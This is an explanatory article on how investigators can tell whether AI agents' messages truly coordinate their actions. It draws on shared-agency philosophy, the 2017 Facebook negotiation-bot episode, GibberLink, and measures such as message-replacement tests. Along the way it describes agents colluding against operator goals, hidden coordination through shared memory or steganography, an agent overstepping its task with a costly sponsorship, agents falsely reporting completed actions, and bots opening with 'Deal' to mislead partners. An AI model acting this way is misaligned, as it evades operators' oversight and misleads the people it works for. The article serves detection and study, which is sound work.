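# Telling genuine coordination from performed coordination in communication between AI agents

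## What would make coordination between agents real?

An AI agent is a language model or other trained system that can act as well as write, for example by placing an order, running a program or voting. Companies run many agents side by side, and the agents often send each other messages in ordinary language. Some of these messages read like plans to act together, such as to hold a price or stop working. Sometimes the agents carry out the plan, and sometimes they behave exactly as they would have without the conversation. The wording of the messages is a poor guide to which is happening, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing can produce a convincing plan whether or not the agents will carry it out.

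Suppose a retailer has a northern and a southern warehouse, and a different agent restocks each. Either agent can buy from supplier A or supplier B, and the retailer wants each to take whichever offer is better that day. One morning the northern agent writes to the southern one, "let us both order from supplier B", and the southern agent agrees. From this exchange, an onlooker can't tell whether the agents will both order from B because they agreed to, order from B because it is cheaper anyway, or go on ordering from A as though they had never written.

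### What an investigator can look at

A language model only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, for instance by sending an order to a supplier's website and returning the reply to the model. Engineers call this software a harness or scaffold, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and the harness together as the agent.

The *transcript* here is the record of what the agents wrote to each other. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for the complete record of a run, including tool calls and reasoning. When studying coordination, it helps to separate the messages from the *action log*, the record of what the agents did outside the conversation, including which supplier got an order, for how much, at what time, and which attempts failed. Even an agent working alone can say it did something it didn't do. In Anthropic's example,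 an agent says at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This *chain of thought* is useful because it may contain a reason for an order ("the southern agent and I agreed on B"), but it is still text from the same model and may not match what produced the order. A model's *activations* are the numbers its neural network computes as it reads and writes. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from those numbers, such as whether a statement is deceptive. In the supplier case, researchers might train a probe to predict, from the northern agent's activations as it writes its proposal, whether it will place the order.

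### Acting together and acting alike

Coordination between agents is *genuine* when their actions fit together because of the messages they exchanged. It is *performed* when they write as if they were coordinating but the messages do not affect what they do.

Real coordination is hard to identify mainly because it depends on why the agents act. The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered about a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagined the same people making the same movements as dancers in a piece staged there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* uses these cases to show that a record of people's movements cannot distinguish acting together from acting alike. Searle put the difference in the dancers' intention, which each could express as "we are running to the shelter". A plainer difference is that the dancers would have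 no reason to run without the choreography, while the people caught in the rain would run anyway. Similarly, two agents that both order from the same supplier on a day when it is cheaper may each be responding to the price rather than coordinating.

Actions can also fit together without being alike. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) gives the example of Kate and Dan, who make dinner together, Kate making the appetizer and Dan the lasagna. They need not know each other's plans in detail, but they cannot both use the same pan at once, and they have to speak up if they foresee a conflict. Ordering agents could likewise agree to take turns, with north ordering from A and south from B one week, and the reverse the next. An investigator who searched only for matching orders would miss this coordination.

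### Bratman's three features

In an influential 1992 account of how people act together, the philosopher Michael Bratman named three features of "shared cooperative activity": mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to mutual support. Grosz and Kraus list these features while designing a formal model of teamwork for computer agents. In the supplier case, responsiveness means that each agent adjusts its ordering to what the other intends and does. Commitment to the joint activity means that each intends that the two of them order from B, which is more than intending to place its own order. Mutual support means that each is ready to help the other complete its order.

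Bratman adds that the participants' detailed plans must mesh. If you and I both intend that we paint the house, but I plan to paint it green all over and you plan to paint it purple, we do not share an intention to paint it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each of us must also be disposed to restore the match if it breaks down, so an accidental match is not enough.

*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) restates the account using the example of two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they travel together and that this come about partly through the other's own intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of the car. Each keeps the intention, other things equal, only as long as the other does. All this is largely out in the open between them.

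Responsiveness leaves the clearest trace in the records. If supplier B runs short and the northern agent switches to A, followed by the southern agent, an investigator can compare the two log entries with any message sent between them. There ought to be some such signal, since partners have to communicate changes and detect them, as Hoffman (2003) points out in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*. But responsiveness alone is weak evidence of genuine coordination. Bratman borrows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's example of strangers on a crowded sidewalk, who keep adjusting to one another to avoid colliding but are not walking together. Two ordering agents could likewise adjust to each other through the market, each reacting to how the other's purchases change prices.

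Commitment can be observed only when an agent would gain by abandoning the plan. When B is cheaper, an agent has reason to order from it with or without a commitment. When A undercuts B, an agent that stays with B, or writes to its partner before switching, is behaving as a committed agent would be expected to. A tester can create this situation by lowering A's price. The tester can also make the southern agent withdraw. On Bratman's account, the northern agent should then drop the plan, whereas an agent that simply favoured B would keep ordering from it.

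Support becomes visible when one partner gets into trouble. Intending the trip to Boston puts rational pressure on each traveller to help the other with the luggage if needed. Similarly, B's website might reject the southern agent's order because it lacks a product code, and the northern agent might send the code. Help like this is hard to explain if the agents' agreement was only words. A lack of help is weaker evidence that the coordination was performed, since, as Hoffman notes, Bratman settled for requiring only a commitment to help in some relevant circumstance.

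The intention that *we* do this can't be observed directly, and a model can easily write a sentence declaring it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on legal liability for harm involving AI agents, applies Bratman's conditions to a human working with an AI system. It finds a "functional illusion" of shared activity, in which the system adjusts to feedback, divides a goal into steps and keeps track of the task, but does not form the intentions that would make the activity shared. Yao may well be right about intentions, but this is a weaker reason to dismiss coordination between agents, because Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary. He allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function. Whether anything inside a language model qualifies is unsettled, but a tester can at least check whether that function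 is fulfilled.

### Causes and effects outside the conversation

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a shorter test that needs no theory of intention. In early February 2026 he wrote about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that was four days old and already full of new religions and political movements. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, he left it to philosophers to decide whether the agents felt anything and asked whether their words had real causes and real effects outside the site.

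As an example of a cause, Alexander takes an agent's post saying that it hates its work on a cryptocurrency site. He asks whether the agent is really working on one, whether it is more likely to post this when the project is full of bugs, and whether it picks a drop-shipping site over a crypto site if its owner later lets it choose. For effects, he imagines a religion that forbids tool calls on the Sabbath, and asks whether the believers' owners would find their ordinary projects at a standstill one day a week.

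Someone playing a barbarian at a Renaissance fair might ask at each moment what a real barbarian would do, and do it so faithfully that he raises a horde, robs the bank, beats the police and takes over the town. It would then be hard to claim that he was only role-playing. Alexander similarly observes that an agent which pretends to write a program, and produces a working one, has written the program. By this standard, whether coordination is real depends on its effects, and Alexander judged Moltbook that weekend "not too real yet".

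Applying the test to the supplier case means checking whether the northern agent proposed B because of something about B, such as a run of prompt deliveries, and whether anyone's orders changed afterwards. The effects matter more here than the causes. Even if the northern agent invented its reason for preferring B, the two agents have coordinated if the southern agent orders from B because of that reason. Causes matter more for working out whose plan it is. Alexander regards an agent whose owner typed "organize an agent strike" as merely executing an order.

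The test should also require that the message have its effect through what the other agent does. If a manager is alarmed by the exchange and shuts both agents down, the message has had a large effect outside the conversation, but the agents haven't coordinated.

### Does it matter whether the agents meant it?

Judging coordination by its effects alone doesn't distinguish failure from pretence. Suppose both agents try to order from B, but B's website rejects the orders because the retailer never opened an account there. At another retailer, two agents exchange the same messages but never visit B's website. Neither retailer has bought anything from B. But if both retailers open accounts overnight, the agents whose orders were rejected will probably be buying from B tomorrow, and the agents that only talked will not. The difference between a plan that failed for lack of skill or access and a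 plan nobody meant to carry out matters most just before the obstacle disappears.

Alexander conceded much of this. He blamed the agents' failures largely on their limited endurance. The Claude model he had in mind could finish programming tasks that take a person four hours about half the time, and he expected that limit to rise quickly. He also did not know whether agents competent enough to carry out their pretend plots would begin plotting for real or step back and treat it as a game, and counting effects in February 2026 could not have settled that question.

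A real effect can also occur with no sign that anyone intended it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes. The prompt presented the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and mentioned no other agents, but all four shared it. Two of them held halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and its partner those of 659838 (39), and each had to report the product, 1326, without seeing the other's number. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model, both partners got the joint answer right in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version of the experiment that another researcher built independently. When the researchers gave each agent a private store without changing the prompt, both partners got it right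 in 0 of 50 runs in each version.

The notes changed what their readers did, but that doesn't show that the agents wrote them to be read. GPT-6 Astra's agents wrote down their halves of the problem in all 50 runs with the shared store and all 50 with the private one, which Abrahamsson and colleagues interpret as agents keeping notes for themselves. The equal rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the agents couldn't tell the two stores apart, so an agent that hoped for a reader would have written in both. The agents' recorded reasoning is stronger evidence. Of 381 agents in the main study that held half a problem and had read another agent's entry, only 21 referred to any other party in their reasoning, and none of GPT-6 Astra's 100 did.

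This counts as genuine coordination if the agents' actions only need to fit together because of what the agents communicated. Bratman's account requires intention, and by that standard nobody has shown that the agents acted together. Philosophers disagree about whether joint action requires intention even in humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions polluters whose combined pollution causes severe environmental damage that none of them intends, and leaves open whether they caused it jointly.

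The two views are closer if an intention is understood as a bundle of dispositions. Bratman allows that much of what a partner intends may be tacit, and may show itself in something like an "oh darn it!" reaction on having let the other down. Alexander similarly treats the agent's hatred of crypto work as a state that obstacles cause and that influences later choices. The difference between judging by effects and judging by intention is then the difference between asking what the agents did and asking what they would do if the price moved, the partner withdrew or the website began to accept their orders. A tester can learn a good deal about what they would do by arranging those conditions.

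Which question matters depends on the decision. A retailer deciding whether to cancel this week's orders needs to know what the agents bought and whether their exchange influenced it, but not what they intended. Similarly, Abrahamsson and colleagues advise system operators to separate and log any storage that agents share, because it works as a communication channel whatever the agents intend. Yao wants courts to take a similar approach and use the interaction log to find where an agent departed from the task its user had authorized. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao does not think judges can settle such cases by examining the user's intent or the agent's internal workings, because intent is hard to prove from vague instructions and methods for interpreting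 neural networks are not yet reliable enough to use as evidence.

Decisions about what to allow next, by contrast, depend more on what the agents would do under new conditions. Before the retailer raises its agents' spending limits or moves them to a more capable model, it needs some idea of whether the talk that led to nothing last week would lead to orders after the change.

### Talk and action, in four combinations

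Comparing the transcript with the action log gives four possibilities.

| | Both agents order from B | The orders show no joint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **They wrote "let us both order from supplier B"** | Talk and action | Talk only |
| **They wrote nothing of the kind** | Action only | Neither |

The retailer asked for the better offer each day, so a pact to use B regardless of the offers would be *collusion*, meaning coordination toward a goal that the operator did not approve. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides such cases into direct collusion (talk and action), attempted collusion (talk only) and hidden collusion (action only).

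When the agents agree to order from B and the southern agent then does so, the agreement may have caused the order, or B may have had the better offer. The most useful test is to rerun the exchange with the same prices and stock, but with the message removed or changed to name A instead of B. If the southern agent still orders from B, the message made no difference. The test needs more than one rerun because a model's output varies from trial to trial.

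If we find only talk, we still need to know whether the agents tried to do what they discussed. An attempt usually leaves evidence, such as a rejected order, a failed login at B's website, or a chain of thought that works out quantities for B. It also matters whether a person told the northern agent to write something provocative. If so, the message is evidence of that person's instructions, but only weak evidence of what the agent would do with its purchasing account.

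Action without talk has the most possible explanations. Both agents may be reading the same price list. They may be copies of one model, which will often make the same choice from the same facts. They may be reacting to each other's orders, passing information through something that nobody set up as a channel, as the agents with the shared notes did, or hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text (steganography). An investigator can follow the private-store comparison in the arithmetic experiment by cutting the suspected channel, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the agents' actions still match.

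An investigator needs the days with neither talk nor a joint pattern to judge the rest. Suppose each agent, left to itself, orders from B on 80 days in 100. If their choices are independent, both will order from B on about 64 of the 100 days (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) without any agreement. If both follow the same price list, and B is the cheaper supplier on 80 days, both will order from B on all 80. A match on 75 days would then look suspicious against a baseline of 64 but ordinary against one of 80, so the baseline has to come from runs in which the agents see the usual prices but cannot communicate.

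## What happened with Facebook's negotiation bots in 2017?

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained two programs to bargain with each other. In some training runs, the programs' messages turned into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". By the end of July, news outlets in Britain, Australia and India had reported that Facebook shut the programs down because they had invented their own language.

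The story is right that the bots' wording drifted away from English, but wrong that the researchers shut them down in alarm. Nobody seems to have tested its third claim, that the strange wording carried any meaning between the bots.

### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues wanted to build programs that could negotiate with people. In their game, two players divide a pool of five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each player has private point values for the objects, set so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player but they can't both score 10. The players chat until one of them marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters the split it thinks they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries differ, or if they give up without a deal, which they may do after ten turns.

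The separate entries are actions outside the conversation, like the orders in the supplier example. Two players can both write "deal" and still enter different splits.

The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate the players. It used the point values and the conversation so far to predict the next word, and at the end it predicted the split. The model wrote fluent English but bargained badly. In *Deal of No Deal?*, the slides of a talk on the project, Lewis gave the example of a player who announces "I'll take everything" and a model that replies "Sounds good to me!"

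To make the bot bargain harder, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Bots negotiated with other bots, and each bot's score was the number of points it got from the final deal. Lewis's slides attribute the garbled exchange to this stage. The paper covers the problem in one sentence, which says that the researchers kept one of the two models fixed because updating both "led to divergence from human language".

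The remedy had two parts. The learning bot practised against a frozen copy of the imitator, which kept responding as it had learned to from human dialogues. The learning bot also kept training on human dialogues, with one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

These measures kept the drift small. Lewis and colleagues scored each model on perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts messages written by people, so a lower score is more human-like. The imitator scored 5.47 and the bot with reinforcement learning scored 5.86. The two did about equally well at ranking the message a person had actually sent among 2,083 candidates. The researchers add that higher perplexity need not mean worse English, since a bot that bargains differently will also choose to say different things.

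### Why a reward for good deals changes the English

At the start of reinforcement learning, the bot still imitates people. At each point in a message, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, giving high probabilities to the words a person would have used. It picks words according to these probabilities, finishes the game and receives its points.

The training algorithm then compares those points with a running average. It raises the probability of every word the bot wrote in that game if the deal beat the average, and lowers it if the deal fell short. Later words get a larger adjustment, because the algorithm multiplies the adjustment's weight by 0.95 for each step back from the end of the dialogue. With an average of 5 points and a deal worth 8, the last word gets a weight of 3, and a word twenty places earlier gets about 1.1 (3 × 0.95²⁰).

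This calculation doesn't take into account whether the English is good. Suppose the bot happens to write "balls balls to me" where a person would have written "I want the balls", and it gets its 8 points. The algorithm makes the whole string more likely, including any words that did nothing to bring about the deal. It would have done the same for a grammatical sentence that led to the same deal. Imitation training would have counted each ungrammatical string as an error, but here such accidents can accumulate over thousands of games, because far more strings of words are ungrammatical than grammatical.

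If a bot's partner still reads messages as a person would, garbled requests tend to confuse it and lead to worse deals, which limits how far the bot's language drifts. That limit disappears when the partner is learning too. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes how speakers and listeners that learn at the same time can adapt to each other and move away from the way people use words. The two bots may settle on a private code in which writing "balls" twice means two balls. Or each bot may fall back on a habitual split, whatever the other writes. The transcript could look like gibberish in either case.

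Researchers call this *language drift*. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a gradual loss of the original language's grammar and meaning when training rewards only task success. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used a translation game, which let researchers check at each step whether the meaning had survived. Training on the task reward alone produced repetitive wording, which fits Alice's "to me to me". Adding a reward for natural-sounding text made the messages more grammatical, but the words still did not reliably keep their meanings.

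The meaning of a message can drift while the message stays readable, and this happened to a mild degree with Facebook's finished bots. They would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed the people they were negotiating with. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bots had learned from the human dialogues that partners rarely kept bargaining after a message that began this way. The bots used these phrases to get their own offers accepted, so the phrases no longer showed that a bot had accepted an offer.

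The lack of any reward for English is enough to explain why the bots drifted from it. Some accounts, including *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), add that the bots drifted because the new wording was more efficient. But the reward included no bonus for brevity, and the messages weren't brief. Bob's lines end in long rows of full stops, and Alice's repeat the same two words until they break off.

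Kahn's point that this kind of drift happens during training is better supported. Once training ends, agents do not change their wording this way, however long they talk to each other. Drift is still a problem for developers, though, because they now use reinforcement learning heavily to teach models to reason. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines training in which a program checks whether the model's answers are right. Its results suggest that such training, on reasoning tasks new to the model, led DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, to mix English and Chinese in its text.

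### How the shutdown story grew

The phrase "their own language" came from the company. Facebook announced the research in a blog post on 14 June 2017. The paper mentions divergence from human language, and in the post Facebook added that "the agents developed their own language for negotiating". Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic noticed the remark within days. The Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017), dated 16 June, quotes her calling it "a buried line" that offered a glimpse of the future of language. On 20 June, LaFrance published a longer sample of the exchange in an article that survives in Nextgov's reprint, *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). Bob's side begins "i can i i everything else".

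None of this caused a panic. On 14 July the design site Co.Design asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quotes the introduction to the story, by Mark Wilson, in which researchers realised that the bots were chattering in a new language: "Then they stopped it." Wilson explained why in the article. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told him there had been no reward for sticking to English, and Lewis said the team wanted bots that could talk to people. But "Then they stopped it" was easy to quote without that explanation.

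The next day Elon Musk warned a meeting of US governors that AI was a threat to human civilisation, and on 24 and 25 July he and Mark Zuckerberg argued about it in public. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story about the bots then spread. A story on the website Inquisitr on 29 July led to one in Tech Times on 30 July, which the Indian news agency IANS cited in a report that many Indian outlets ran. Inquisitr and several other sites had put the garbled lines from Wilson's article into a story about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. IANS placed the incident a few days after the argument between Musk and Zuckerberg, but Facebook had published the research in June.

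By 1 August the story had spread widely. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking in their own language* was one of the calmer versions. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Gizmodo found that a British tabloid had quoted a robotics professor as saying similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots.

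In a Facebook post on 31 July, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and argued that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. The BBC sent a technology reporter to look into the claims, and The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported the result on 2 August. Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down".

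Lewis said that the team "stopped those experiments" in which the bots weren't using English as people do, and then used other techniques. So the researchers ended some training runs, which is routine in machine learning. When BOOM asked whether Facebook had shut the bots down or reprogrammed them, Wilson similarly said that reprogramming a bot probably involves shutting it down for a moment.

The dates support the denials, though these came from people with an interest in calming things down. The June paper described both remedies as routine details of the method, six weeks before the headlines about an emergency. The team also released its code and continued the same kind of training. In December, *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) described a new model that separates what a message means from how it is worded. This design let bots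 practise against each other and make better decisions without drifting from English.

### Did the strange wording mean anything?

The researchers thought the bots' repetitive phrasing had meaning, at least loosely. Lewis told Snopes that the bots had a simple language "in some sense". Batra compared it to someone saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, an analogy that Snopes and Gizmodo both repeated. Journalists went on to offer translations. Kahn rendered Bob's "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". Quartz suggested that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange", although the game had no oranges in it. The Register described the bots as exchanging information and, a few lines later, as "spewing nonsense".

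The linguist Mark Liberman was more careful. In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, he was willing to call the bots' system a language in the loose sense of "machine language". He doubted that it resembled a human language, but noted that there was too little information to tell.

The closest thing to evidence of genuine coordination is a Facebook spokesperson's remark to LaFrance that conversations like Bob and Alice's sometimes still ended in successful deals. This is weak evidence because bots could sometimes agree by chance. The example pool in Facebook's post, two books, one hat and three balls, can be divided in 24 ways (3 × 2 × 4), so two bots that entered splits at random would agree about once in 24 games. "Sometimes" could mean little more than that. Even a high rate of agreement would not show that the words helped, because both bots see the same pool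 and could match by habit, for instance if the bot that writes first always takes the balls.

A later experiment shows that this can happen. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries in a game based on Facebook's. The agents started with no language but could send each other strings of arbitrary symbols. The researchers also trained agents whose messages were all replaced with the same dummy symbol, so they carried no information.

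Selfish agents, which earned points only for their own share, made no better deals with messages than without. They reached 75% of the best possible joint score when they could send symbols and 77% when they could not. Most of their messages were one symbol repeated, whatever the items on offer. A classifier trained to guess the agents' private values from the messages was right 21% of the time for one agent and 25% for the other, compared with 20% by chance.

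Agents rewarded for the pair's combined score did learn to communicate. They reached 99% with symbols and 95% without. The classifier correctly predicted the second agent's values 81% of the time but the first agent's only 26%, so the second agent was reporting its values and the first was mostly listening. The first agent still sent messages, such as a row of identical 3s, which a reader of the transcript could easily have mistaken for half of a conversation.

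Facebook's bots were selfish in this sense, which is slight evidence against a working code. But they started with English, so words like "balls" may have kept some of their meaning as the grammar broke down. The number of "i"s changes between Bob's lines, and Alice's lines switch between "zero" and "a ball". A code would need this kind of variation, but the bots also chose their words partly at random, which would produce it too.

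Checking would not have been difficult. The researchers could have looked at whether the number of "i"s varied with what Bob wanted or received across a few thousand drifted games. They could have trained a second pair with the messages blanked out, as Cao and colleagues did, and compared the deals. Or they could have replaced a single message partway through a game and seen whether the other bot entered a different split. *Deal or No Deal?* reports none of these tests on the drifted bots, understandably, since the researchers regarded the drift as a fault to fix.

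Comparing agents with and without messages can also show that the messages help a great deal. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had language models negotiate over limited supplies, with and without a chat beforehand. When the models' interests clashed most, joint efficiency was 18.0% without messages and 63.2% with them. If Facebook's bots had shown a similar gap after their language drifted, that would have been strong evidence that they were using a working code.

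### GibberLink, 2025

In February 2025, a viral video of two AI voice agents raised another alarm about machines abandoning human language. The agents are discussing a hotel booking by phone, find out that they are both AI, and switch from English to electronic chirps. TechCrunch's *GibberLink lets AI agents call each other in robo-language* (2025) reports that the software engineers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built the project at a weekend hackathon in London. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that co-hosted the hackathon, promoted the project as a way for agents to recognise each other and switch to something more efficient than speech.

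The agents switched because their developers had told them to. According to the project description quoted in *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, each agent had a tool to call once it realised that it was talking to an AI and the other side had confirmed the switch. Calling the tool ended the voice call, and the software continued the same conversation as data encoded in sound. GGWave, the open-source library used for the encoding, already existed, and anyone can decode the chirps by playing the video to its public web demo. Neither these chirps nor the 2017 exchange counted as steganography, because they didn't pass for ordinary English.

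The switch was genuine coordination, since each agent changed over only after the other had agreed. But the idea came from Starkov and Pidkuiko, who had instructed the agents to switch. Retellings are already starting to omit this. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites the demonstration as a sign that agents "have begun to leave the human codebook", and describes two agents that detected a machine on the other end and switched, without mentioning the instruction.

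## Do the messages change what the other agents do?

Nobody checked whether Alice's garbled lines changed the split that Bob entered. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides that check into two. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages are statistically related to what it sees or does, and *positive listening* if a message it receives changes its behaviour.

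The northern agent is signalling if it writes "B" on the days when it orders from B, even if the southern agent never opens the messages. Coordination through messages also requires the southern agent to listen. Lowe and colleagues surveyed the measures that researchers were using on trained agents and found that most detected only signalling.

### Two measures and a worked example

*Speaker consistency* is a measure of signalling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*, meaning the amount that the message reduces uncertainty about the action:

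SC = Σ p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of action and message. p(a, m) is how often action a and message m occur together, and p(a) × p(m) is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. If actions and messages are unrelated, every ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0.

The *causal influence of communication* measures listening. It uses the same formula, but *a* is the other agent's action, and the probabilities come from an experiment. The researchers insert each possible message in turn, keep everything else the receiver sees the same, and record how likely the receiver is to take each action. They repeat this for many situations and average the results.

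Suppose the northern agent writes "A" or "B" equally often. The southern agent orders from B 90% of the time after "B" and 20% of the time after "A", so it orders from B 55% of the time overall. The message "B" and an order from B occur together in 45% of cases, compared with 27.5% (0.5 × 0.55) if they were unrelated, so this combination adds 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.275) = 0.320 to the sum. The other three combinations add 0.332, −0.109 and −0.146. The total is about 0.40 bits, where one bit would settle an even choice between two suppliers.

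If the southern agent orders from B 80% of the time whatever message it receives, the total is zero, even if the agent answers every message with "agreed, B it is".

An investigator can't get the listening figure by counting in old logs alone. If both agents read the same price list, the northern agent will write "B" on the same days that the southern agent orders from B, and the count will show a strong relationship even if the messages have no influence. Counting can also miss real influence. Suppose B is short of stock half the time, and the southern agent copies its partner when B has plenty and does the opposite when B is short. Every order then depends on the message, but over the whole year the southern agent orders from B equally often after "A" and "B". Lowe and colleagues use a similar case to criticise an older measure that pools all situations before calculating.

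### Agents that signalled without listening

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on matrix games, in which each agent picks an action and a table gives both agents' payoffs for every pair of choices. Each agent had two, four or eight actions to choose from. The agents first took turns sending each other one of four, six or ten symbols, without any penalty, and then acted at the same time. Their interests overlapped only partly, and both could see all the payoffs.

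The agents never learned to communicate when every round used the same payoff table. When the researchers drew new random payoffs each round, which made a partner harder to predict, speaker consistency rose well above the level for random messages. In one pair that they plotted, an agent clearly signalled its next action. The agents seemed to have learned to announce their moves because announcements helped.

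To check, the researchers trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. An agent's messages could no longer affect its partner, but they still matched the agent's own actions just as well.

| Speaker consistency | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
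| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for talking and acting | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The causal measure supported the same conclusion, though its scores are easy to misread. By the formula, a message that changes nothing should score zero, but the lowest scores that Lowe and colleagues report are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the number of symbols available in each game. Their calculation presumably added this constant, so each score has to be compared with the minimum for its game. The averages were 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303, which means the messages mattered least in the largest game, even though its average was the highest. The score was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of the smallest games, 97.9% of the middle ones and 99.9% of the largest.

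The signalling came from how the researchers built the agents. One network processed the payoffs, and two small output layers read its final result, one to choose an action and the other to choose a symbol. That final result is like a map with a point for each game. An output layer can only divide the map with straight lines, so training moves the games that call for action 1 to one side and those that call for action 2 to the other. The message layer divides the same map. Even random lines will tend to leave many of the action 1 games on the same side, and the agent will send similar symbols for them. This is why the symbols matched the actions even when the message layer had no training, and why separate networks nearly eliminated the match, leaving only a remnant in the four-action game.

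An accidental signal was probably of little use to the partner. When the researchers trained classifiers to predict an agent's action, the classifiers did about as well without its message as with it, because the payoff tables already contained the information.

Language models share this feature despite being built differently, since the same network writes an agent's messages and its orders. If the northern agent writes "B" and then orders from B, that is some evidence about the northern agent, but not evidence that the southern agent noticed the message.

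### Why not just delete the messages?

To test whether agents use the messages they receive, it is better to train one set with messages and another without, as Cao and colleagues did in their negotiation game, than to cut the channel after training and see whether behaviour changes. Lowe and colleagues advise against cutting the channel for agents that learned with one, because neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. An agent that has always received a symbol may play badly when it receives a blank, even if the symbols never affected its choices.

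Deleting a message to see what changes can also miss the message's influence. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied copies of the language model Qwen3 that pass each other their internal working memory instead of text. On 100 grade-school maths problems, receiving a message lowered the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. A message of similar length that the sender had produced for a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points, which is 5.17 points worse than the right message. The receiver therefore did use the content, but receiving any message at all lowered its accuracy by about as much as the right content raised it.

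On harder problems, the same model gained 15.00 points from receiving a message. A message about the wrong problem produced 8.33 of those points, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the sender having worked on the right problem. This estimate is rough because it comes from one run of 60 problems.

A message can also carry useful content that the receiver could have produced itself. In another comparison, Zhang and Emu had the receiver write the message to itself with the same amount of computation. On the grade-school problems, the receiver scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's. That difference was within the margin of error, so there was no sign that the second agent was needed.

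### Replacing a message between language-model agents

With language models, investigators can rerun an exchange with a changed message (a *message replacement test*) without any retraining. They save the southern agent's full context from just before the message arrived, edit the message, let the agent continue, and record which supplier gets the order. The agent's reply matters less, because it can agree politely without changing its order.

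The choice of replacement determines what the test shows:

- Changing "B" to "A" and nothing else tests whether the named supplier matters.
- A message from another day keeps the length, tone and habits of the sender but removes what was specific to this day.
- A paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the wording. If the effect survives, the meaning was probably responsible (if it vanishes, something may be hidden in the wording).
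- Filler text shows how much comes from receiving any message at all. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), on language models playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, includes a similar control, in which agents put out ten numbers without any instruction to communicate.

An edited message may be one the sender would never have written. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how to avoid this by changing a fact that only the sender can see and leaving the receiver's own information alone. In the supplier case, the investigator would show the northern agent a different price and let it write its own message. If the southern agent's order then changes, the change must have come through the message.

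The number of reruns needed depends on the size of the effect. Twenty reruns of each version will almost certainly reveal a drop from 90% to 20%. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% four times out of five takes about 290 of each, at the usual 5% significance level. Letting each rerun continue for a few days also helps, because the southern agent might ignore the message today and act on it tomorrow.

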